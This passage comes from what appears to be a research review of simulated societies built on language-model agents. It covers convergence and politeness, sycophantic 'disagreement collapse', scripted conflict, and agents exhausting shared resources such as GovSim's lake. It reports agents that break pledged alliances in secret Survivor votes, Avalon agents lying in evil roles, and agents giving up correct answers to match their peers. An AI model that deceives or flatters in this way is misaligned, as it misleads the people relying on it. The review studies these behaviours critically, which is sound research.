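Park and colleagues' paper describes a separate model call for each speaker, but Zhou and colleagues found that the initial version of the code generated conversations in Script mode, where one call writes every speaker. If the published run did the same, one call wrote both a guest's proposal for a Shakespeare reading at Isabella's party and her acceptance of it. Chuang's agents, however, wrote and answered tweets one at a time, so Script mode can't explain their convergence.

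### The model recognises the experiment

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science. If a prompt resembles a famous experiment, the model may recognise it and write the behaviour that the theory predicts, much as a human volunteer may try to give the researcher what she seems to want. This would produce agreement only where agreement is the expected result, so an experiment famous for betrayal should produce betrayal. Disguising the experiment should weaken the effect in both cases.

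Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies of simulated societies from 2023 to 2025. (This is a different Zhou, though two of the researchers worked on both papers.) The name PIMMUR comes from six principles, each with a matching pitfall:

- Profile: the agents have no distinct traits, so identical weights lead to identical behaviour.
- Interaction: the agents react to figures supplied by the researcher and never to one another.
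- Memory: the agents keep nothing from earlier rounds.
- Minimal control: the prompt tells the agents to show the behaviour under study.
- Unawareness: the set-up makes it obvious which theory the study is testing.
- Realism: the researchers compare the outcome with an idealised mathematical model instead of data about people.

The team could not access the frameworks of eight studies, so it assessed the other 34. Only three, including Smallville, met all six principles. (The paper gives the share with at least one violation as 90.7%, though 31 out of 34 is 91.2%.) To test for recognition, the team showed five models the prompts from all 34 studies and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. They also judged that 65.3% of the prompts steered the agents too heavily, but this figure is probably too high because the models tended to count ordinary personality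 traits as steering.

The team then reran five experiments with the problems removed:

| Experiment | Main change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.11% to 32.78% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | Share of "balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
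| Message passed along a chain of 15 agents | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message moved away from the original faster |
| Following the majority | A round-table discussion replaced a count of how many peers chose each answer | Agents followed the majority less, and in some settings not at all |
| Making friends in a growing network | Conversations replaced a list of how many friends each agent had | The distribution of friendships came closer to Twitter's |

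The majority experiment tests agreement most directly, but its rerun doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The discussion made the famous set-up harder to recognize, but it also removed the explicit count. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a bare statement that everyone agrees can more than double the rate at which a model gives in, so removing that kind of statement might by itself explain much of the change.

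The experiment on friends and enemies separates the causes better. It concerns a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, in which a group of three is balanced if, for example, all are friends or two friends share an enemy. Some agents named Heider's theory in their reasoning. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26%, and more varied profiles lowered it by 14%. Interaction alone made almost no difference.

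Recognising the experiment changes how agents behave. But these agents were conforming to a theory, not becoming friendlier, because a balanced group can contain enemies. Recognition is also a weak explanation for the courtesy in Smallville, which passed the PIMMUR audit on unawareness.

### One shared model, or training to please?

Agents built on one model may agree because they are copies of each other or because developers trained them to please. Mixed-model groups can help show which. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), Yao, Shang and colleagues compared same-model and mixed groups of agents, running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, as they debated questions from two tests. They took the debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right and measured the share that did not end with everyone right, which they call disagreement collapse.

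| Debaters | Collapse on MMLU Pro | Collapse on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 63% | 82% |
| Two Llama | 62% | 86% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 55% | 80% |
| Three Qwen | 32% | 43% |
| Three Llama | 37% | 49% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27% | 43% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 33% | 52% |

Mixing models made little difference, and the mixed group with a Llama majority did worse on CommonsenseQA than three copies of Llama. Adding a third agent had a much larger effect. But "collapse" includes debates in which the agents never stopped disagreeing, so a high collapse rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents gave in.

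Yao and colleagues also found that individual agents that abandoned correct answers more often scored higher on sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.902. The two measures overlap a good deal, because a model judge gave high sycophancy scores to agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning of their own.

The researchers could raise or lower agreeableness with eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who values independent thinking to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony. For two copies of Qwen, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed between 81.98% and 83.87% across 45 combinations of these prompts, and it was lowest with two peacemakers. Accuracy varied somewhat more for pairs of different models, from 78.95% to 82.06%. A shared model may therefore limit how much personas affect accuracy, but the differences are small.

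The bargaining experiment by Zhou, Su and colleagues is better evidence that training makes agents agree. The two agents shared a model both before and after the additional training, but the proportion of scenes that ended in a sale rose from 30% to 93%. The new conversational style, not the shared model, therefore explains the increase. However, the agents learned that style from scripted dialogue, not from human raters, and the base models in Kumarappan and Mujoo's quiz gave in even though they had not been trained to please.

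On this evidence, being copies of one model looks like the weaker of the two explanations. Training can make agents much more agreeable, and models already tend to repeat what is in the prompt before that training begins. Being copies may still matter indirectly, because if copies tend to start with the same answer, a newcomer with a different view is more likely to face a unanimous group, which is when models give in most.

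To separate the explanations in an actual town, researchers would need to vary the number of models and their training independently, while keeping the personas and the stakes the same:

| Town runs on | If a shared model causes the agreement | If training to please causes it |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | Quiet | Quiet |
| Several tuned models | More conflict | Quiet |
| One base model | Quiet | More conflict |
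| Several base models | More conflict | More conflict |

If all four towns showed little conflict, the feedback loop would be the more likely cause. Researchers could check this by having agents privately record their positions before they talk and again after every few turns. Each character would need its own model call, because a single call writing every character could itself suppress conflict. The agents would also need something to fight over.

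Comparing base and tuned models is also difficult in practice. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they may need differently written prompts, and a change of layout alone can alter the result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same strategic persona as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The layout changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point. Researchers would therefore need to see the same difference between a base-model town and a tuned one under several layouts before drawing much from it.

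## How do designers add the conflict that does not arise by itself?

A designer who wants conflict among polite agents can change the characters, the stakes, the course of events or the model itself. The table lists six methods, ordered by how much the designer dictates. The order is approximate, because a designer who writes a persona instructing a character to pick fights dictates more than one who adds a rule about voting.

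| Method | What the designer fixes | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed personas | Temperaments or views that clash | Whether the clash matters in a given scene |
| Secret or incompatible goals | What each agent wants, and that not all of them can have it | How to pursue it, and whether to compromise |
| Rules that force elimination | That somebody loses, and when | Who loses, and by what means |
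| Staged events | A deadline, rumour or theft at a chosen moment | How to respond |
| A director | Corrections while the simulation runs | What happens between corrections |
| A retrained model | How readily the model writes failure and harm | Whatever the prompts leave open |

### Difficult characters

Rewriting a persona is quick, but the effect may not last through a conversation. Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, in *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, built a text game modelled on the television show Survivor, in which agents running on GPT-4 vote one another out. Agents told to disagree often did so in their first line, but as the conversation went on, they tended to compromise and became more willing to form alliances. The program stored a summary of each conversation in both agents' memories, so the agreement carried over into later rounds. Thudium and colleagues don't report how often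 this happened, but it fits the finding by Mooney and colleagues that telling opponents to take a firm stance slightly raised agreement between them.

Personas did change how the agents behaved. In 17 games, three "charismatic" agents played against three "aloof" ones. The charismatic agents started conversations three to four times as often, while the aloof ones searched and walked around the map nearly twice as often. The charismatic agents won 82% of these games, against the 50% expected by chance. When two of them faced four aloof agents, they won 7 of 21 games, which is what chance predicts. Disagreement seems harder to sustain than charisma or aloofness, perhaps because each friendly reply goes into the next prompt.

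Personas can also create too much conflict. In *AgentDynEx*, Sahni, Ma and colleagues asked five graduate students who had experience as teaching assistants to recreate tense situations they remembered. One participant simulated a frustrated student at office hours. The first version of the student was so aggressive that the participant thought a real student would have faced disciplinary action, and rated the simulation 2 out of 7 for realism. After the participant toned down the student's temper and gave the simulated teaching assistant some de-escalation techniques, the rating rose to 6.

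The Moral RolePlay benchmark, published in 2025 in *Too Good to be Bad*, suggests why subtle antagonists are hard to get. Models played characters less well the more villainous the characters were, and they tended to replace scheming with plain aggression, so a designer who asks for a manipulator may get an openly aggressive character instead.

### The same scene with and without a clash of goals

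Incompatible goals give even a pleasant character a reason to oppose someone. An earlier version of *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of high-school students looking for prom dates. Alice is shy, secretly likes Bob and dreads going alone. Bob is popular and interested in Felicia, and he would be devastated if she turned him down. The following scene is invented but uses these motives.

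In the first version, the three personas describe the students only as friends who are looking forward to prom. Alice suggests they all go together, Bob offers to drive and Felicia says it sounds wonderful. They could talk for an hour without disagreeing, because each can have everything they want.

For the second version, the designer gives Alice and Bob the goals above, each visible only to its owner, and adds a rule that students may attend only in pairs. Three pairings are possible:

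| Who goes together | Alice's goal | Bob's goal | Who stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Met | Not met | Felicia |
| Bob and Felicia | Not met | Met | Alice |
| Alice and Felicia | Not met | Not met | Bob |

No pairing satisfies both Alice and Bob. Bob asks Alice, as a friend, to find out whether Felicia would say yes. Alice can help him, put him off, confess her feelings or tell him that Felicia already has a date. Her prompt doesn't tell her which to choose. If the designer had also written that Alice will lie to keep Bob away from Felicia, her behavior would be scripted as well as the stakes.

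As with the two friends on the road trip, each character needs its own model call, or the secrets won't stay secret.

The pairing rule also matters, because agents will look for a way around the clash. Sahni and colleagues ran a prom scenario seven times with seven students, so that one would be left without a date. Five runs produced behaviour that the set-up had not dictated. Students suggested going as a group in two of these runs and helped each other find dates in two others. Some students accepted more than one partner, which would look like betrayal in a log, but they had forgotten their earlier promises.

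Another scenario, in which a manager was to promote only one of four software engineers, produced more rivalry. In two of the seven runs, an engineer secretly competed with the others while pretending to motivate them. In two more, an engineer helped colleagues, hoping that the group's success would lead to promotion.

### Voting someone off the island

Elimination rules guarantee that someone loses. In the standard version of the Survivor game, eight agents each take five actions per round and then vote in secret to remove one player. When two remain, the six eliminated players choose the winner. Someone has to leave every round, so an exit is not evidence of hostility. How the agents choose and what they say to one another beforehand are more interesting.

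Conversation made up 72.6% of all actions across 23 games. Thudium and colleagues describe one round with three players left, Akua, Marisol and Jamal. Akua and Jamal each propose an alliance to Marisol, who accepts both. The conversations are full of trust, mutual respect and good luck wishes. Later Marisol and Jamal agree to vote against Akua, and Marisol then assures Akua that the two of them will support each other.

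In the secret ballot, Akua and Jamal both vote against Marisol, and Marisol votes against Jamal. Each had just pledged an alliance to the person they vote against. Their conversation has a tone that would suit Smallville, and the conflict appears only in the votes, so anyone who measured only the conversation would miss it.

It is less clear how much strategy lay behind the votes. The program stores conversations in the memory of every agent at the same location, and Akua was there when the other two discussed voting Akua out. Yet Akua explained the vote by saying that Marisol had been quietly building alliances and could be a threat in the final, and didn't mention that discussion. In another game, Akua voted out Eliana, an ally since the first round, for fear of losing to her in the final, which sounds more like strategy.

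The prompts also pointed the agents towards double-dealing, because at the end of each round the program searched their memories with a question about what alliances or betrayals to expect next. GPT-4 probably recognised Survivor too, although the prompts never named it. One agent repeated the show's slogan, and another mentioned "challenges", a feature of the show that nobody had described to the agents. Some of the double-dealing may therefore come from what GPT-4 had learned about the show.

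### How well agents lie when their role requires it

In the board game Avalon, some players have to deceive the others to win. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, had six GPT-3.5 agents play it. Four players are good and two, Morgana and the Assassin, are evil. Only the evil players and a good player called Merlin know who is evil. Each round, the players discuss and vote on a small team to send on a quest. The team members then secretly play success or failure cards, and one failure card makes the quest fail. The good side needs three successful quests to win. The evil side wins if three quests fail or if the Assassin works out who Merlin is, so Merlin has to share what he knows without giving himself away.

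Lan and colleagues' agents won all ten games they played as the evil side against simpler agents on the same model, though they seldom lied about who they were in the first round. In that round, Morgana claimed a false identity in 10% of games and the Assassin in 15%, or two and three games respectively if those rates cover all 20 games in the experiment.

The researchers describe this deception as spontaneous, but Morgana's prompt included an instruction to always pretend to be a loyal servant. Given that instruction, 10% is low, but Morgana could also hide her role by not mentioning it, and the count leaves out lies in later rounds.

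When playing on the evil side, the agents voted to sabotage quests 84.0% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the simpler agents. The program may have inflated these figures, because it counted any unclear answer in a quest vote as a vote for failure. It also counted unclear answers about the choice of team as agreement, which could make the players look more willing to follow a leader than they were.

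On the good side, Merlin and Percival, who both had inside knowledge, also shared too much of it in the first round, even though the evil players could hear everything. This looks like the habit of a helpful assistant, and here it could lose them the game.

The experiment shows that an old model could play a treacherous role well enough to beat weaker opponents. It gives little evidence of how well a current model would lie, or whether people would have believed Morgana. It also does not test whether agents deceive when their role doesn't require it.

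### Staged events and a director

Designers can also add events during the run. In Ma and colleagues' prom example, the user notices that the students feel no urgency about finding a date, and the software suggests adding a teacher who reminds them that prom is coming. A deadline like this makes it harder to keep putting off a choice that will disappoint someone, even though nobody has been instructed to quarrel.

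The AgentDynEx software also has a director, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before a run, the user defines the agents, their possible actions and the locations, along with milestones (events that should happen in order), a stopping point and signs of failure. During the run, Claude reads the logs and checks them against this plan. If the agents get stuck, it proposes a "nudge", which moves an agent to another place or makes it say something. A human can also nudge agents by hand.

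A director is meant to keep a simulation on course while leaving room for surprises, and conflict often needs that help. Before building their director, Sahni and colleagues ran four scenarios seven times each without one, and only 6 of the 28 runs finished. In the promotion scenario, four runs failed because the engineers completed their tasks but the manager never announced who had won, so the rivals had no decision to react to.

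In the main evaluation, Sahni and colleagues tested six set-ups on seven other scenarios, including a debate, a school election and a dispute-prone household of roommates. Each scenario had five milestones. In three of the set-ups, the software had first reviewed a trial run and revised the starting instructions. They ran each set-up on each scenario three times, for 20 to 25 minutes, and kept the best run, which left 42 simulations.

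| Set-up | Average milestones reached (of 5) | Reached milestones with unplanned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 0.71 | 3 of 5 |
| Automatic nudges | 2.43 | 11 of 17 |
| Human nudges | 3.00 | 14 of 21 |
| Revised instructions, no nudges | 1.14 | 5 of 8 |
| Revised instructions, automatic nudges | 2.71 | 13 of 19 |
| Revised instructions, human nudges | 4.86 | 22 of 34 |

Nudging clearly helped the simulations reach more milestones. The share of milestones with unplanned behaviour stayed between 60% and 68%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Sahni and colleagues take this as a sign that nudges preserve the agents' freedom. The comparison is too small to establish that, since the runs without any help reached only five milestones in total. Three of the researchers also judged what counted as unplanned, and the category includes kindness as well as conflict.

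A nudge can control agents more than the name suggests. To make an agent speak, the program writes into the agents' memories, so the words come from the director rather than the agent. When a group of friends was planning a trip, the automatic director kept pushing them to choose a destination before they had settled the budget, while a human director let them finish. In an earlier experiment, Ma and colleagues had a model revise the instructions for a debate, and it made the moderator stricter about ending discussion. The debate reached more of its planned events, but the moderator became so dominant that the other agents stopped talking.

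### Retraining the model

Developers can train a model to stop rescuing characters. Latitude, the company behind the text adventure AI Dungeon, says players complained that existing models were too kind, so it trained a model called Wayfarer to let a player's character fail and die. This is the company's account of its own product, and it concerns how a narrator treats a player. The same training won't necessarily make simulated characters argue with each other.

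The bargaining experiment by Zhou, Su and colleagues is independent evidence that a modest amount of training can make agents more agreeable. Training on conversations where people refuse, walk away or hold a grudge might make them less agreeable. But the retrained model would then be less agreeable in every scene, including those where the designer wanted the characters to get on.

### Does a script show only what went into it?

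A scripted quarrel is good enough for a game designer if it entertains the player. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to learn how agents or people behave, because a character that acts hostile when prompted to shows only that the model can follow a prompt.

Weak validation makes the problem worse. Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 review of simulations built on language models found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked believable. A scripted quarrel can easily pass that test because the designer wrote it to look like a quarrel. The office-hours simulation has the same weakness. Its realism rating rose after the participant had adjusted the characters to match a remembered event, so the higher rating mainly shows that the adjustment worked.

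Sahni and colleagues agree that designers should create the conditions for a behaviour instead of instructing agents to perform it. They give the example of a teacher who expects stressed students to hand in work late. Their own case study didn't always follow this principle. One participant simulated two students working on a project, and set a milestone in which they would struggle because one thought the other's work was poor. In the next milestone, that student would confront the professor. The director steers the simulation towards its milestones, so in this case it was steering the students towards a quarrel.

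One reply to the objection is that a script can set the stakes without dictating how the agents behave, and the same example also supports this. In the second run, the students arranged to meet outside class and one of them never turned up. The other waited, got angry and went to the professor, who told them to submit separate work. The participant had planned the confrontation, but the agents came up with the missed meeting and the professor's solution, which are the parts a teacher might learn from.

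This reply works only if someone checks which parts of the behaviour the prompts asked for. In Survivor, the rules required a vote and the agents decided to break their promises, but the question about betrayals and the resemblance to the show may have influenced them. A better test would keep the vote, remove both cues and measure whether the agents broke promises as often. Researchers could also run the game without elimination. If the agents make the same pledges and keep them, the stakes are a good explanation for the betrayals.

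### How long scripted hostility lasts

Hostility that exists only in a persona appears to fade quickly. Thudium and colleagues saw it soften within a single conversation, even though every prompt in their game included a summary of the agent's persona. Chuang and colleagues kept agents divided with a strong confirmation-bias prompt, but their instruction was much blunter, and single tweets gave the agents less opportunity to compromise.

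Conflict that comes from the rules can last longer because each round renews it. The Survivor agents faced another vote however warmly they spoke. In Avalon, the sides even became more distinct, as players cooperated more with their teammates and less with their enemies from round to round. The good players without inside knowledge were slower to do this because they first had to work out who their enemies were.

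All these runs were short, though. Survivor lasted at most seven rounds and Avalon five, and the AgentDynEx simulations stopped after 25 minutes. None of them tested whether a feud would last through several simulated weeks of friendly daily contact.

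## Why do groups of one model exhaust a shared resource?

Agents that share a lake have a conflict of interest even if no one tells them to quarrel. The lake is a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks as they do. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put groups of five agents running on the same model in charge of a lake, a pasture or a river. Most groups used up their stock within a simulated year, many in the first month.

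### Five fishers and a lake

The platform, GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation), gives all five agents the same instructions and a name each: John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, every ton earns its fisher $1,000, and each fisher's goal is the best income in the long run. The prompt asks for neither greed nor cooperation. Each month has four steps:

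1. **Harvest.** Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents want more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton, until none are left.
2. **Disclosure.** A mayor, whose lines come from the program, announces how much each agent caught.
3. **Discussion.** The agents talk in a group chat, and each then notes anything it should remember for its planning.
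4. **Regrowth.** The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

A run lasts up to 12 months. The fish stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and nobody can catch anything more. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, five shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the other, five factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of its water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles at the end of each month.

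The sustainability threshold is the most a group can take in one round without leaving the stock smaller in the next:

f(t) = max{x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is the group's total catch and g is the growth factor. Since g is 2 in GovSim, the condition becomes 2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2. The group can safely take up to half the stock, which for a full lake means 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows what happens if the agents stick to a fixed catch.

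| Monthly catch | Stock at the start of each month (tons) | Harvest that empties the lake |
|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 100, 100, 100, … | None |
| One takes 12, four take 10 | 100, 96, 88, 72, 40 | Fifth |
| All five take 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Fourth |
| All five take 12 | 100, 80, 40 | Third |

At 12 tons each, the group takes 60 tons in the first month and leaves 40, which double to 80. The second harvest leaves 20, which double to 40, and the third takes everything. Each fisher ends up with about 32 tons, compared with 120 for a full year at 10 tons a month. Early on, the damage is easy to repair. With 80 tons in the lake, one month at 6 tons each would leave 50, which would double to 100.

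This is a social dilemma because restraint helps only if enough of the group joins in. Suppose Kate takes 10 tons a month while the other four take 12 each. The stock goes from 100 to 84 to 52, and the third harvest empties the lake, just as it would have if Kate had also taken 12.

Piatti and colleagues measure survival time, the number of months before the stock collapses, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months. They also record how much each agent gained, how equally the agents shared, and over-usage, the share of harvests that exceeded the threshold. Over-usage can mislead because it ignores how far those harvests exceeded the threshold. For example, agents on Llama-2-13B, a small open model, emptied the pasture in the first month with an over-usage of 14%, while agents on GPT-4o kept it going for 6.6 months on average with an over-usage of 25%.

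### Empty before anyone had spoken

The results cover 16 models available in the first half of 2024, with five runs per scenario. Only five of them ever sustained a stock for the whole year.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
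| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 8 out of 15 runs (about 53%). Claude-3 Opus survived in 7, only one fewer, so the order of the top two means little.

With seven of the other eleven models, the agents took the entire stock in the first month of every run in every scenario. Each month begins with the harvest, so these agents had not yet talked to each other, and an argument could not have caused the depletion.

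The results depended heavily on how the resource was described, even though the arithmetic was the same. Groups of GPT-4-turbo agents survived every run as fishers and none as shepherds. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents track only one quantity, fish, whereas the shepherds have to relate sheep to grass. That doesn't explain why Claude-3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the lake. With five runs per scenario, some of this could be chance, but a difference between 0% and 100% survival is hard to dismiss. Any restraint these models show with one shared resource doesn't reliably carry over to another.

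Groups that survived could also be too careful. GPT-4o's fishers lasted the full year in all five runs but caught an average of 71 tons each, out of a possible 120. In one printed conversation from a GPT-4 run, the group has just caught 49 tons, one below the threshold, and the lake is about to refill completely. John worries that they are too close to the threshold, and Kate proposes lowering the limit to 40.

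### Foresight, greed or failure to agree?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to poor foresight. In their view, the models fail to work out how a greedy catch would affect the group over time. To test this, they gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills:

- predicting next month's stock if everyone takes a given amount
- choosing a catch without talking to the others
- calculating the sustainability threshold when told that everyone takes the same amount
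- calculating the threshold without that assumption.

Models that did better on these problems also survived longer. Depending on the test, scores accounted for 69% to 92% of the differences in average survival time. The 92% came from the test of choosing a catch, which is the least informative of the four because it is almost the same task as the simulation's harvest step. The other three are better evidence, though a correlation across models can't rule out that stronger models survive longer for some other reason.

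Some models could calculate the sustainable threshold but didn't use it when they had to decide how much to take. When asked directly for the fishery's threshold, Llama-3-70B was right every time if it could assume equal catches, and 76% of the time without that assumption. Yet when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in only 4% of cases, and in the simulation its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run. In the river scenario, Claude-3 Opus calculated the threshold almost perfectly but chose a sustainable output only 10% of the time, and its groups never got past the first month. Piatti and colleagues use the word "inability", which is too strong for such cases.

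Greed alone doesn't explain why the agents exhaust the lake, even though each agent's goal was its own income. Emptying the lake in the first month gives each fisher an average of 20 tons, a sixth of what a year of restraint would bring. An agent that cared only about its own long-run income would therefore hold back if it expected the others to do the same.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats overuse in GovSim as individually rational, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes it to poor foresight. The first explanation is plausible if each agent expects the others to overfish, because one agent's restraint then achieves nothing. The second fits better with the results for Llama-3-70B, whose agents emptied the lake before they had seen anyone else overfish. However, an agent could expect the others to overfish before seeing them do it, and survival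 times alone can't show what it expected.

In one experiment with GPT-4o, a newcomer joined four established agents after three months. It was scripted to care only about making money, not about whether any fish were left in the future. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although the other agents were now scripted to care about their village. The difference is only three runs out of 15, but it suggests that the original agents had not been as reckless as the newcomer.

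To test the role of agreement, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for four of the more successful models. They report that agents without discussion overused the resource by 22%, meaning percentage points. Averaged over the printed results, the share of harvests above the threshold rose from about 24% to about 45%. The effect on survival was much weaker. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's fishers survived every run without discussion, and Qwen-110B's lasted longer without it than with it, at 10.2 months against 6.6. Discussion helped agents settle on limits, but seven models failed before they had a chance to use it.

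### "What if everyone did this?"

If agents overfish because they don't consider the combined effect of everyone's catch, reminding them of it should help. Piatti and colleagues based their reminder on universalisation, the principle in moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a set number of tons, the sustainable amount.

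The reminder extended average survival by about four months, excluding combinations of model and scenario that had already reached the twelve-month maximum. Llama-3-70B's groups went from surviving one month to surviving all twelve in the fishery and pollution scenarios, but still collapsed in the first month in the pasture. Claude-3 Haiku's groups also went from one month to twelve in the fishery, but survived only 2.2 months in the pollution scenario.

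The sentence may teach a moral lesson, but it also gives the agents the number they would otherwise have to calculate. GPT-4o's results help separate the two effects. Its fishers were already surviving every run and catching too little, so a moral appeal for restraint should have left their catch unchanged or reduced it. Instead, it rose from 71 tons each to 117. For this model, at least, the sentence worked mainly as information about how much they could safely catch. A better test of the moral principle would be to ask agents what would happen if everyone did the same and let them work out the number.

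### Replications and mixed groups

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the universalisation sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The replication leaves out the pasture and the river, where GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had done much worse, so it is evidence that large models can sustain the fishery, not shared resources in general.

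Curvo and colleagues also tested mixed groups of DeepSeek-V3, which did well in the fishery, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini. One group had four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, and another had two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents. They conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. If so, running every agent on one model is risky because, if that model overfishes, the group has no stronger model to suggest a better limit or set an example.

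Copies of one model can also fail because they make the same choices. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents on one model had to pick up different balls at the same moment without communicating. Two agents would choose the same ball, detect the collision, change their choices in the same way and collide again. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify who should take which ball. With the model's randomness turned off, the pair never finished the task, with or without labels.

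Randomness helps only up to a point. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over K balls, their chance of picking different ones is at most:

1 − 1/K

With eight balls, that is 87.5%, so even perfectly even random choices would collide one time in eight.

Yuan and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks each agent to work out a division of labour from the situation and its own label. They tested it in GovSim without the discussion step or the universalisation sentence. Total gain was 400, compared with 207 for a prompt that asked agents to predict one another's moves and respond to those predictions.

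Fishing a shared lake, however, doesn't require agents to make different choices. If all five take 10 tons, the stock survives, and copies of one model should settle on the same amount more easily than unrelated agents would. Thinking alike therefore can't by itself explain why copies overfish. It makes the outcome depend more on the model's first idea, because all five copies are likely to choose the same catch, whether it is sensible or disastrous.

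### An energy reserve that selfish agents could have kept

More recent models have also drained a shared stock. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, placed four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 around a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short. It can store energy privately, contribute energy to the reserve, request some from it or switch off part of its own demand. The utility grid covers any remaining shortfall, but the agent should avoid relying on it.

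The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity service running. It also warns that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but doesn't tell the agents to preserve it. The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The reserve S doesn't simply double like the fish in GovSim. It regrows by:

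r · S · (1 − S/K)

Here K is the reserve's capacity and r is its growth rate. The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full and stops regrowing when it is empty. The researchers kept the agents' combined need at 11 kWh per round and changed only r, so that this need was below, equal to or above the most the reserve could regrow in a round.

They measured the average shortfall below the half-full level, where 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half and 1 means it was always empty. The table also includes a computer calculation in which each user looks after only its own service.

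| | Need 20% below peak regrowth | Need equal to it | Need 10% above | Need 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated selfish users, patient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Calculated selfish users, impatient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

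All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet their needs and drained it when it couldn't. In the harshest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with a practically empty reserve. Peak regrowth was 9.17 kWh per round, so the agents could have prevented this by each giving up roughly 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of their night-time demand. Draining the reserve left the agents themselves worse off, since more than 90% of the grid energy they had to fall back on came in the second half of the run.

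Self-interest alone was not enough to cause the collapse. The patient calculated users cared only about themselves but still preserved the reserve. They valued each round at 95% of the one before, so service ten rounds away was worth about 60% of immediate service. The impatient users valued each round at 90% of the one before, which lowered that figure to about 35%, and they drained the reserve about as much as Grok did. The collapse therefore also required users to give too little weight to the future, which fits the explanation that Piatti and colleagues gave for GovSim.

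Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim to know why the models behaved this way. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows and a failure to coordinate could all lead to the same result. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort in the harshest condition, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve. This suggests that too little reasoning isn't the only problem.

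They call the result a coordination failure, meaning independent choices led to harm the agents could have avoided. But each agent was looking after its own supply, so in Hammond and colleagues' terms, the drained reserve is a conflict rather than miscoordination.

### Groups of up to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. They had each model write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into code, so that the model didn't have to be called in every round. They asked for two kinds of strategy, "collective" and "selfish", using several synonyms for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, one of which involved a shared resource.

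In that game, a group of n players draws on a stock S for 20 rounds. A restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive player takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains, and it grows back completely. If everyone is intensive, nothing remains. The players know only how many of them were restrained in the previous round.

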